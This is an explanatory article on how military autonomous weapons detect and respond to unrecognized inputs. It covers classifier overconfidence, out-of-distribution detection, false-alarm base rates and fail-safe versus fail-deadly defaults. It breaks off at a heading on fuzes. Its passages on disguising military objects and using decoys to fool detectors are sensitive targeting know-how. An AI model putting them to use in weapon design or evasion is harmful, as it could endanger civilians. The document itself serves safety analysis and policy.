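# How military autonomous systems should behave when they meet inputs they do not recognize

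## Autonomous weapons and the inputs they fail to recognize

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Its software relies on descriptions of targets that engineers prepared beforehand, and any battlefield contains things those descriptions don't cover. An *unrecognized input* is sensor data or a situation that the system cannot reliably match to anything its makers designed, trained or tested it to handle. The weapon's *default behaviour* is what it does when no rule or confident classification determines its response. It may hold fire, continue, change course, ask an operator or disable itself.

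A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. Suppose one is searching for air-defence radars, using a camera, a receiver for radar transmissions, and a library of profiles of three radar vehicles that the enemy uses. At the edge of its search area, it detects a truck with a dish on a mast. The truck is transmitting in roughly the band those radars use, but its shape fits none of the three profiles. It could be a new radar, an old one under a camouflage frame, a television crew's satellite van, or a mobile weather radar. The munition has perhaps twenty minutes of fuel left, and jamming has cut its radio link.

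### From activation to engagement

Five steps lead from switching such a weapon on to the explosion, and an unrecognized input can enter at any of them.

People activate autonomous weapons. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that people set a loitering weapon's time in the air, search area and target category in advance. Those settings depend on assumptions about what the area will contain, which can become wrong while the weapon is flying. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists changes in the context for lethal force after launch among the causes of failure.

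In *detection*, the sensors pick an object out of its background. Automatic target recognition software performs this step and the next. According to a review that Boulanin and Verbruggen cite, the software worked reliably in good weather against a plain background, but its rate of false detections rose significantly in bad weather or clutter.

*Classification* gives the object a label. In the classic design from the 1970s, the software checks whether the object's signature matches a template in a library. The criteria are coarse: shape and height for a tank, speed or radio emissions for a missile, sound for a submarine. Newer systems replace the templates with a neural network trained on example images. The truck with the dish causes trouble during classification.

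In the *selection* step, the software ranks the labelled objects by criteria that people set beforehand and picks which to attack. Unless the designers pass along the classifier's uncertainty with its labels, the software can't distinguish a weak match from a strong one from this step on.

*Engagement* is the dive itself. It lasts seconds, which is long enough for an ambulance to pull up beside the target.

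### Who selects the target

Types of weapon differ in how much a person takes part in this sequence, and the usual terms for them are American. The US defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, both selects and engages targets with no further intervention by an operator, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses nearly the same definition. One fielded example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that finds and destroys radar emitters. According to Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the Harpy dates to the early 1990s and arguably met the US definition even then.

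An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon also selects its own targets, but its design lets an operator intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. This definition closely follows *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons. Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, is an example.

A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. The directive counts "fire and forget" homing missiles as semi-autonomous, including those that lock on only after launch. Brimstone, a British anti-armour missile, is semi-autonomous as long as its crew has selected the vehicles it attacks.

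The amount of human judgement applied to an unrecognized input differs by type of weapon. A person has already chosen the homing missile's target, but something else may be in the seeker's field of view when the seeker switches on. The directive relies on tactics and procedures to keep that chance small. A person watches Phalanx but may not be able to do much, because militaries use the automatic mode of such defences when there is too little time for a human to respond. Nobody watches Harpy, so its response to an unrecognized input depends entirely on its default behaviour.

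Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on policy as much as on engineering. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognize, track and coordinate attacks on targets on their own. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each engagement. If an order or a failed link removes that approval, the same drones become autonomous weapons that follow whatever default their software happens to contain.

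Failure to recognize inputs matters more in late 2026 than it did when Boulanin and Verbruggen counted 49 systems that could engage targets without direct human involvement. Most of those systems defended against incoming projectiles, and machine learning for target recognition was still confined to experiments. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) reports that both sides in Ukraine have since fielded drones that use AI to recognize targets, navigate and guide themselves in, but that a battlefield dominated by fully autonomous drones has not yet arrived. The Ukrainian news agency UNN reports in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) that AI helps drones and missiles hold their course and find targets under jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

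Russia's V2U drone reportedly perceives, selects and engages targets with no operator control. Just Security dates its deployment to February 2025. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes the Geran-4, a drone Russia unveiled in 2026 that uses machine vision to detect and strike targets on its own. In *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, Kakissis (2026) reported that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had warned that AI might take the lead in battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

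Armies want these functions in large part because jamming can cut a weapon off from its operator. In those same conditions, the weapon cannot ask the operator about an input it does not recognize, though that is the default most people would pick first.

### Four kinds of unrecognized input

The truck with the dish is an *object of an unknown class*. The library has no entry for it, and the software cannot add one in flight because template-based software cannot learn new signatures after deployment.

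A *known object in unfamiliar conditions* is a different problem. Suppose one of the three radar vehicles is in the library, but engineers collected its images in summer and it now stands under snow with its mast folded. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) describes this weakness as brittleness, meaning that performance often drops fast outside the training data, even when a person would expect the change to be irrelevant. The paper also shows how testing can hide brittleness. Engineers may train a system on many landscapes but validate it only in temperate Europe. As they tune it to pass there, it can get worse in the tropics, including in terrain that its training data covered.

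War itself causes such changes. In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) point out that the environment drifts further from the training data the longer a conflict lasts, and that an army may change its uniforms. Machine-learning researchers call inputs *out-of-distribution* when they come from conditions or classes that differ from those in the training data. The term covers both the unknown truck and the snowed-in radar.

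Sensors that contradict each other can produce an unrecognized input even when each reading is ordinary. For example, a munition's receiver may detect the pulse pattern of an air-defence radar while its camera shows a delivery van at the same spot. The cause could be a decoy transmitter, a disguised radar, or a faulty receiver. The rule that combines the readings sets a default for such conflicts, even if its author didn't think of it as one. The munition holds fire if the rule requires both sensors to agree, and attacks if either one is enough.

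The last case is a *situation the software has no category for*. Suppose the truck is one of the three radars after all, in good light and with every sensor in agreement, but its crew is standing beside it with their hands up, or medics are pulling wounded people out of the cab. The software has recognized the truck correctly, but it has no representation of surrender or rescue, and more pictures of radar trucks would not provide one. Boulanin and Verbruggen found only one system that had anything of the kind, Samsung's SGR-A1 sentry robot, since retired, which could detect when a person's arms were held high. The other systems in their survey could not detect that a target had surrendered or that civilians surrounded it.

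Just Security describes a less obvious case. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. Each tank is still recognizable, but the group that a human selected no longer exists, and it is unclear whether the swarm may search for the tanks one by one.

A *confident misclassification* differs from all of these. Suppose the truck is a weather radar, but the classifier labels it an air-defence radar with a score of 99 per cent. The system detects no problem, so even the most cautious default is not triggered and the attack proceeds as designed. UNIDIR's list of causes also includes civilian objects that the software falsely identifies as targets. Better classifiers, tests in the right places and limits on where commanders send the weapon all help.

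When an autonomous weapon meets an unfamiliar input, it can flag the input as unknown or confidently misidentify it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in the desert, returning a wrong label when it would ideally return none. How often each outcome occurs depends on how well the system can detect that an input is outside what it can reliably classify. Default behaviors for unrecognized inputs apply only to the inputs that the system flags.

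### Defaults that nobody chose

A weapon has a default response to objects it does not recognize, even if its designers never discussed one. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that template-matching systems "simply ignore everything that does not match the predefined target." This follows from how matching works, without a separate rule about holding fire. If the munition over the road ignores the truck, it keeps circling and runs out of fuel some minutes later with a live warhead aboard. What it does at that point is also a default.

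A neural classifier tends the other way. For each class *k* it knows, it computes a score $z_k$, and it then commonly turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the truck scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 for the three radar types. The formula converts these scores to shares of 63, 23 and 14 per cent, and a classifier with no reject option (no way to answer "none of these") labels the truck as the first type of radar. An object that resembles none of the three might score ten points lower for each type, but its shares would be the same, because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores. The 63 per cent therefore shows how much better the first label fits than the other two, but not whether any of them fits well.

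If the network's only classes are radars, it assigns all 100 per cent of its probability to targets, whatever the camera is pointing at. Sensible designers add a class for "other vehicles", but the network learns that class from examples too, and a truck with a dish on a mast may look more like a radar than like those examples.

Developers can also openly choose attack as the default. In June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) carried a senior Ukrainian defence industry figure's account of a test two years earlier, in which drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reported that ten quadcopters flew toward the front near Bakhmut and that two Russian soldiers died. Two months later, the same outlet's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated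 the report as unconfirmed. If the report is accurate, presence in the area was the only targeting criterion, so no object would count as unrecognized, and an ambulance would qualify as a target as readily as a tank.

### Why the choice is hard

Suppose a munition encounters a truck it does not recognize. If the truck is a new radar and the munition flies on, missiles guided by that radar may shoot down an aircraft and kill its crew. If the truck is a television crew's satellite van and the munition attacks, it kills the television crew. Engineers call a design *fail-safe* when a failure puts the system into a condition it can stay in without causing unacceptable harm. A factory robot usually has such a condition because it can stop. The central question about autonomous weapons and unrecognized inputs is whether any such condition exists when attacking and holding fire can both kill people.

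Weighing the two harms requires a probability that the truck is a radar, but the system's probabilities mean little when it doesn't recognize the input. The harm from holding fire also varies by weapon. If a Phalanx holds fire against a real missile, people aboard the ship may die, while a munition that passes over a radar may leave it for another munition to find tomorrow. Enemies also adapt to how the weapons behave. If the weapons ignore unfamiliar shapes, a crew can weld sheet metal to its radar and keep operating it. If they attack unfamiliar shapes, the crew can set out odd-looking junk so that the other side wastes munitions on it, possibly next to people's homes.

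People have to settle all this before launch, mostly without knowing what the weapon will encounter. ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* warns that users will probably not know who or what such a weapon will strike, or when and where. The Department of Defense wants weapons to meet their mission objectives while keeping the risk of *unintended engagements* to an acceptable level. These are uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The department's directive expressly rules out reducing that risk "by never engaging targets."

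## How a system can tell that it does not recognize something

A munition circling over a truck will follow the default that people chose before launch for unfamiliar objects only if its software flags the truck as unfamiliar. The classifier's confidence score is not a reliable way to do this, because it can be high even for objects unlike anything in the training data.

### Why confidence can be high on a strange object

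The classifier's shares, such as the truck's 63 per cent, only rank the known classes against each other. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that networks made of ReLUs are almost always highly confident far from their training data. ReLUs are simple units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network therefore tends to give a very odd object a high share for one known class rather than similar shares for all of them.

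The reason is geometric. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and inside each region the score for class *k* is a plain linear function, $z_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$. Take an input *x* and multiply it by a growing number *t*. Eventually it enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on the gap between two classes is

$$z_1(tx) - z_2(tx) = t\,(v_1 - v_2)\cdot x + (a_1 - a_2)$$

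Unless the two classes respond identically to *x*, the gap grows in proportion to *t*. As it grows, the exponential in the confidence formula pushes confidence close to 100 per cent, even though the input has not become any more like a radar. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent confidence, a gap of 5 gives 99.3 per cent and a gap of 10 gives 99.995 per cent.

Real images can't be that far from the training data, because pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that this keeps confidence from growing without limit, so the theorem explains a tendency but does not predict the confidence score for any particular truck. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence far from the data, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative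 Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that takes most of the probability as inputs move far away. Both methods target distant inputs, but a truck with a dish on a mast is not very far from a radar vehicle.

A network can also reach the right label for the wrong reason. MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, has been the main benchmark for recognizing vehicles by radar for more than 25 years, and modern networks score about 99 per cent on it. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the vehicle in every image and trained a network on the narrow frame of ground that remained. The network still named the right vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. If a network has learned to use the ground as evidence, it may mistake an unknown vehicle on that ground for a known one.

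### Chow's rule

*Abstention* is a classifier's refusal to give a label because its evidence is too weak. The classic rule for it comes from C. K. Chow, who worked in the 1950s on machines that read printed characters. Let $c_e$ be the cost of a wrong label and $c_a$ the cost of abstaining. If the most probable class has probability $p_{\max}$, giving that label costs $(1 - p_{\max})\,c_e$ on average. Abstaining is cheaper when

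$$p_{\max} < 1 - \frac{c_a}{c_e}$$

If abstaining is a tenth as bad as an error, the threshold is 0.9, and the software abstains from labelling the truck at 63 per cent. If abstaining is half as bad as an error, the threshold drops to 0.5, and the software labels the truck a radar on the same evidence. For a weapon, wrongly attacking and wrongly holding fire also differ in how bad they are. With three classes, the highest share can never fall below a third, so if abstaining is more than two-thirds as bad as an error, the classifier never abstains.

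Chow's rule gives the lowest average loss if the probabilities are correct and the object belongs to one of the known classes. A blurred image that could be either of two known radars meets those conditions well enough. The unknown truck belongs to none of the known classes, but the calculation still divides all the probability among them. Even so, testing the highest share this way remains a common baseline for detecting novelty.

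### Energy and distance scores

Out-of-distribution detection tests whether an input resembles the training data. A detector computes a score $S(x)$ that should be high for familiar inputs, and flags the input when $S(x)$ falls below a threshold $\lambda$. The methods differ mainly in how they compute $S$.

The *energy* method uses the raw class scores, before the software converts them to shares:

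$$S(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

(Researchers usually put a minus sign in front and call the result the energy.) With raw scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, the truck gets 2.46. An object that scores ten points lower for every radar type has the same shares but gets −7.54, so the energy score can distinguish the two. It can still fail with ReLU networks, however, because their raw scores can grow as an input moves away from the data.

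*Distance* methods look inside the network. Just before its last step, a network has reduced the image to a list of numbers, the feature vector $\phi(x)$, and images of the same vehicle usually end up near each other. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, describe a widely used version, the Mahalanobis distance. It treats each class as a bell-shaped cloud with centre $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma$ (a table of how the features vary together), and measures how far the input lies from the nearest cloud:

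$$D(x) = \min_k \sqrt{(\phi(x) - \mu_k)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x) - \mu_k)}$$

The covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where the known vehicles hardly vary.

The nearest-neighbour method does not assume bell-shaped distributions. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested it at US Navy and Air Force laboratories in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. They ran a reference set of familiar images through the network, scaled each feature vector to length one, and measured its distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the set. They then set the threshold so that only 1 per cent of the reference images lay above it. The detector processes each new image the same way and flags it if its distance exceeds the threshold.

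### Open-set recognition

*Open-set recognition* lets a classifier label an object as "none of these". In the formal set-up described in *SmoothOperator* (2026), test images come from a set of known classes and a separate set of unknown ones. The system has to name every known object and reject every unknown one. The task overlaps heavily with out-of-distribution detection, but it concerns only new kinds of object, so a known object covered in snow doesn't count as unknown.

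OpenMax is an early and much-copied method. During preparation, engineers compute the centre of each class in feature space and fit a Weibull distribution, a curve suited to extreme values, to the distances of the training examples from that centre. For a new input, the curve yields a number $w_k$ between 0 and 1 that says how extreme its distance from class *k* is. OpenMax takes that fraction of each class's score away and hands it to an "unknown" class. Leaving out some weighting of the top classes, this amounts to

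$$\hat z_k = (1 - w_k)\, z_k, \qquad \hat z_{\text{unknown}} = \sum_k w_k z_k$$

If the truck lies far from all three radar centres, with $w_k = 0.9$ for each, its scores shrink to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 and the unknown class gets 3.15. The unknown class's share is then 87 per cent. This result depends on the distances, so an unfamiliar vehicle that the network places near a known centre keeps its radar label.

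### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* wraps around any classifier and replaces its single label with a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate. To allow an error rate $\alpha$, engineers proceed like this:

1. They set aside *n* labelled examples that the network did not train on.
2. For each example, they compute $s_i = 1 - p_{y_i}(x_i)$, which is large when the network gave the correct class a small share.
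3. They sort these numbers and call the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ the cut-off *q*.
4. For a new input, the software outputs every label *k* with $1 - p_k(x) \le q$.

With 99 examples and an error rate of 5 per cent, *q* is the 95th smallest value. If *q* is 0.8, every label with a share of at least 20 per cent goes into the set. The truck's shares are 63, 23 and 14 per cent, so its set contains the first two radar types. A set with two members signals to the rest of the software that the identification is ambiguous.

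Conformal prediction produces a set of labels that contains the true one with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, even if the classifier is bad. This guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the examples set aside for calibration and the new input were equally likely to arrive in any order. A battlefield violates this assumption when, for example, the examples come from a test range in summer and the new input comes from a front line in January, where the enemy has repainted its vehicles. An object of an unknown class also violates it, and no set can contain the correct label because that label is not on the system's list. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all inputs, so a system with 95 per cent coverage may be nearly perfect on common lorries and very poor on a rare radar.

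Rainey and colleagues measured a similar failure. Their nearest-neighbour threshold also relies on new images of familiar objects resembling the reference set, which consisted of simulated radar images with heavy artificial noise. Four networks flagged 1.3 to 1.6 per cent of fresh images of the same kind, near the intended 1 per cent. They flagged 16 to 32 per cent of real radar images of the same ten vehicles from similar angles, and 48 to 92 per cent of the simulated images without the noise, although neither set contained a new type of vehicle.

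### What a flag is worth

Even a detector that works as advertised produces mostly false alarms when novel objects are rare. Take 1,000 contacts, of which 10 are novel, and a detector that catches 95 per cent of novel contacts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It catches 9.5 of the 10 on average and also flags 49.5 of the 990 familiar ones. That makes about 59 flags, of which about one in six is right, and on average half a novel contact gets through. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of novel contacts, *s* the share of them that the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

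$$P(\text{novel} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent is optimistic. *Open Horizons* (2025) compared four scoring methods on three ready-made image networks, with the threshold set to reject 95 per cent of unknown images. The best combination, an energy score on CLIP (a network trained on pictures and captions together), also rejected 37.6 per cent of known images. The same score on ResNet-50, an older network, rejected 84.7 per cent of them. The table applies these rates to the 1,000 contacts.

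| Novel contacts among 1,000 | False-alarm rate | Flags | Flags that are right | Novel contacts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 19 | 1 in 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5% | 59 | 1 in 6 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 5% | 140 | 2 in 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 37.6% (*Open Horizons*, CLIP) | 382 | 1 in 40 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 84.7% (*Open Horizons*, ResNet-50) | 848 | 1 in 89 | 0.5 |

In the last row, a flag gives an operator almost no information, because one contact in a hundred was novel to begin with. Nobody knows $\pi$ before a battle, and it changes when the enemy fields something new. A commander therefore can't work out in advance how far to trust a flag, let alone what a weapon should do after one.

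### Results on ordinary photographs

Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of novel inputs detected against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged. It equals the chance that the detector gives a random novel input a higher novelty score than a random familiar one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing and 100 per cent is perfect.

Detection scores depend heavily on how much the novel inputs differ from the familiar data. With ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, as the familiar data, the method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) scored 97 per cent on images of textures but 84 per cent on NINCO, a set of objects that resemble the known classes. In a comparison in *SphOR* (2025), OpenMax scored 58 per cent on the hardest image set, and the best method scored 84 per cent. Researchers call inputs that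 resemble the familiar data near novelty and those that differ greatly from it far novelty, though the border is partly convention. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists the wildlife pictures of iNaturalist as near to ImageNet, while *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) lists them as far.

In the broadest of these tests, Krumpl and colleagues tried 21 detectors on each of 56 versions of one network that differed only in training, using eight sets of novel images. No detector was best in every case. More accurate classifiers tended to detect novelty better up to the accuracy of the standard version, about 76 per cent (rank correlation 0.38), but slightly worse beyond that point (−0.08). A manufacturer who retrains a weapon's classifier to raise its accuracy therefore has to test the novelty detector again.

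### Results on radar images of vehicles

Tests on photographs of pets and plants are a weak guide to how well a munition's sensors will detect unknown objects, because radar images have lower resolution, more noise, and less difference between one vehicle and the next. Lee and Kim used MSTAR radar images to test how well methods detect vehicle types that are missing from the training data. With a howitzer and four lighter armoured vehicles as the known types, and tanks, a truck, a bulldozer and an anti-aircraft gun as the unknown ones, OpenMax reached an AUROC of 74 per cent. When they swapped the two groups, it fell to 62 per cent. Another method ranged from 66 to 91 per cent across five ways of dividing the types. So a threshold that works against one set of unknown vehicles may fail against another, and developers cannot tune it on vehicles that the enemy has not yet shown.

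The amount of training data mattered even more. When Lee and Kim cut the training images from 1,784 to 90, the AUROC of that second method dropped from 92 to 53 per cent. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) also reports that more images per known class made held-out vehicles much easier to detect, though they hardly affected the detection of more distant kinds of image. This is a problem for armies, which tend to have few images of the enemy equipment they most want to recognize.

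A network can also classify an unfamiliar input correctly. On the real radar images, the networks of Rainey and colleagues correctly labelled 52 to 78 per cent of the images that the detector flagged as unfamiliar, compared with 76 to 92 per cent of those it passed. The flags therefore gave some indication of error, but a weapon that held fire at every flag would pass over many vehicles it had identified correctly. On a small set of 114 images taken from a steeper angle, the network with the most flags (96 per cent of the images) was also the most accurate, labelling 81 per cent correctly. Another network flagged 88 per cent and labelled only 26 per cent correctly.

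Shaya's experiments with ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types, show how a gap in the library can go unnoticed. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the paper that introduced the set, argues that MSTAR's conditions are too ideal to show that the recognition problem is solved. Shaya trained networks on images of all 40 types taken at a shallow angle of 15 degrees, added images taken at a steep 60 degrees for 30 of the types, and tested the networks at 60 degrees. The networks correctly identified only 9.0 per cent of the test images of the other ten types and mislabelled 89.5 per cent as one of the 30. When the training data included no steep images of any type, accuracy was 22.4 per cent. Adding steep images of the 30 types had made recognition of the other ten worse, apparently because the networks had learned to treat the steep angle itself as a sign of the 30.

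Shaya calls these errors confident, but the experiment counted labels, not confidence scores, so a good detector might still have caught some of them. A simpler remedy, which needs no detector, is to check the angle of each image. The radar's operators know this angle, so software can compare it with the nearest angle in the library for each candidate vehicle and refer the image to an analyst when the gap is large. Safety engineers would call this a check on the *operational design domain*, the conditions that a system's safety claims cover. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, warn that in complex environments it is hard to tell when a system has left that domain. They also point to gaps inside it, where the data were too sparse or the model failed to learn from them. An angle check is easy to add and worth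 having, but it will not catch an unknown truck seen from an angle the library covers.

### When detection cannot be learned

More data and better methods will raise these numbers. But comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). Zhen Fang and colleagues also proved several mathematical limits in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and extended them in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024).

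Their question is whether a training method that sees only familiar examples can get arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the examples pile up. It must do so for every combination of familiar and novel data in some agreed range. Fang and colleagues call detection *learnable* if such a method exists. One condition it has to meet is

$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,\inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

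Here $R^{\text{in}}$ is a detector's error on familiar inputs, $R^{\text{out}}$ is its error on novel ones, and $R^{\alpha}$ is its overall error when a share $\alpha$ of inputs is novel. The symbol inf means the lowest error that any available detector *h* can approach. The left side uses one detector for both kinds of input, while the right side uses a separate detector chosen for each.

A lorry under a tarpaulin is sometimes an ordinary lorry from the training data and sometimes a new missile launcher, and the images are identical. A detector that passes everything makes no mistakes on familiar inputs, and one that flags everything makes none on novel inputs, so the right-hand side of the condition is zero. No single detector can be right in both cases, so the left-hand side is above zero and the condition fails. Detection is therefore not learnable if the agreed range includes every possible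 situation, because that range includes overlaps like this one.

Fang and colleagues also proved an impossibility result that holds even when familiar and novel inputs never overlap. It applies to detectors of limited flexibility (finite VC dimension, which ordinary neural networks have) that can accept infinitely many different inputs as familiar. Intuitively, any training set contains finitely many points, with gaps between them. A gap may correspond to an unphotographed side of a familiar vehicle or to a new vehicle, and the training data can be the same in both cases.

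The theorems do not rule out detection in narrower settings. For standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap between familiar and novel inputs is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but so large that this result helps little in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives a more useful condition. It shows that detection is learnable when a fixed minimum distance separates familiar from novel inputs, under a weaker definition of learning that lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case. Even under this definition, a lack of overlap alone is not enough.

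This fits the benchmarks, where far novelty is easy to detect and near novelty is hard. That is a problem for weapons because much military novelty is near, since a new radar often sits on an old truck. But these are worst-case results, so they don't show that a detector will fail on a particular front. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data are easier to handle than the worst case.

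### When the enemy chooses the input

An enemy has good reason to present inputs that a detector handles badly, and one who has learned something about the detector can pick the worst cases. Benchmarks, by contrast, draw novel images from a fixed collection. A conformal guarantee assumes that new inputs are exchangeable with the calibration data, and this assumption fails when an enemy deliberately chooses inputs that differ from that data in ways that matter.

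An adversary can disguise a military object as something familiar and harmless. If it looks enough like a civilian lorry the system knows, the detector does not flag it. New surroundings can also mislead a system, even without a disguise. In Shaya's tests, networks scored 96.8 per cent on the kinds of ground they had trained on but 22.8 per cent in new scenes. Moving a vehicle from open ground to a factory yard may therefore confuse a classifier as much as repainting it.

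The opposite option, making things look strange, can shield a radar from weapons that ignore unfamiliar shapes, and it can also overload the detector. Adding 100 odd-looking decoys to the 1,000 contacts above raises the number of flags from 59 to about 154. Nearly all the new flags are correct, because the decoys are novel, but they make the few flags that matter harder to find. Operators may also be tempted to loosen the threshold, which would let more truly novel objects pass unflagged.

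Digital tampering can fool detectors too. *HALO* (2025) proposes a more robust detector and builds on earlier research into this weakness. That research includes a 2022 paper by Stanislav Fort on the vulnerability of even powerful detectors of new inputs that closely resemble familiar ones. On a battlefield, an opponent usually has to change paint, shape and placement instead of pixels. This is harder, but the opponent can watch how the weapons react and try again.

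Civilians don't know what the detector's library contains, and a pickup that villagers have turned into an ambulance may match its entries as poorly as any decoy.

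## What a fail-safe default is, and which weapons have one

After a munition's software flags a truck as unfamiliar, the munition still has to do something. Much of the vocabulary for this choice comes from railway and aviation engineers, who have long had to decide in advance what a machine should do when its information is no longer reliable.

### Four ways to fail

A *safe state* is a condition that a system can enter and stay in without causing unacceptable harm. *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010), a subpart of the US Code of Federal Regulations, defines it more strictly for railways, as a state that cannot cause death, injury, illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment when the system fails. No munition that blows itself up could meet this stricter definition, because it destroys equipment even over an empty field. The first definition can allow self-destruction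 because it rules out only unacceptable harm, but someone must then decide how much harm is acceptable, and to whom.

A system is *fail-safe* if it is designed to go into a safe state when it fails. The standard example is a railway signal that fails to red. On many lines, a weak current runs through the rails to a relay, and the signal can show green only while the current holds the relay up. A train's wheels short the circuit, the relay drops, and the signal turns red. A snapped wire or a flat battery has the same effect. The circuit can't distinguish these faults from a train, but red is the right signal in every case. The Code of Federal Regulations requires this kind of design for every control circuit that affects the safety of trains. *Principle, closed circuit* (1968), another part of the code, gives the general rule that equipment goes to its most restrictive condition when something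 interrupts the current.

A *fail-operational* system keeps performing its essential function after a failure. Engineers need this where stopping is dangerous, as it is for an aircraft in flight. Under Law Insider's *Fail-operational flight control system definition*, an automatic landing system qualifies if it can still complete the approach and landing after a failure below a set "alert height". If the same failure happens above that height, the crew can break off the landing and climb away. After one failure the system has no spare capacity left, so if a second follows, the pilot may have to land the aircraft by hand.

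In a *fail-deadly* system, a failure triggers the harmful action, usually to deter anyone from causing the failure. A mild civilian example is a cash box that stains the banknotes with ink when a thief breaks it open. The Soviet Union built a nuclear version called Perimeter, which can reportedly pass on a launch order if its sensors detect a nuclear strike and the leadership is dead. In Britain, each prime minister sets the default behaviour for lost link by writing identical letters to the commanders of the four missile submarines, with orders to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. Nobody else knows whether the orders are to retaliate.

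The terms "fail-operational" and "fail-deadly" can describe the same system when its essential function is to attack. A loitering munition might need an operator's approval for each target but start choosing its own when jamming cuts the link. Its manufacturer could fairly call it fail-operational, but it is fail-deadly for anyone on the ground because the failure widens the set of things it may attack.

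### What a fail-safe design needs

Red works as a default because it is acceptable whether the block of track holds a train or a broken wire. To put this generally, let $\theta$ stand for the unknown fact and $\Theta$ for all the values it might have. Let *R* be the set of states the system can still reach, $H(s,\theta)$ the harm from being in state *s* when the fact is $\theta$, and *h* the most harm anyone is prepared to accept. A fail-safe default exists if

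$$\exists\, s \in R \;\; \forall\, \theta \in \Theta : \; H(s,\theta) \le h$$

That is, at least one reachable state is acceptable whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. It is easy to confuse this with a much weaker condition:

$$\forall\, \theta \in \Theta \;\; \exists\, s \in R : \; H(s,\theta) \le h$$

Under the weaker condition, each possible fact has a good response, but the response may differ from one fact to another, so the system has to know the fact to choose correctly. The munition over the road often meets only this condition. Flying on may be acceptable only if the truck is a television van, and attacking only if it is a radar. If the system can't tell which it is, choosing means weighing one error against the other, which a signal engineer never has to do.

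The set *R* also changes with time. A train needs a long distance to brake, so a red signal is useful only if the driver sees it early enough. And the state has to remain acceptable for as long as the system is in it. A train that obeys a red signal by stopping in a burning tunnel is still in serious danger.

### Fuzes

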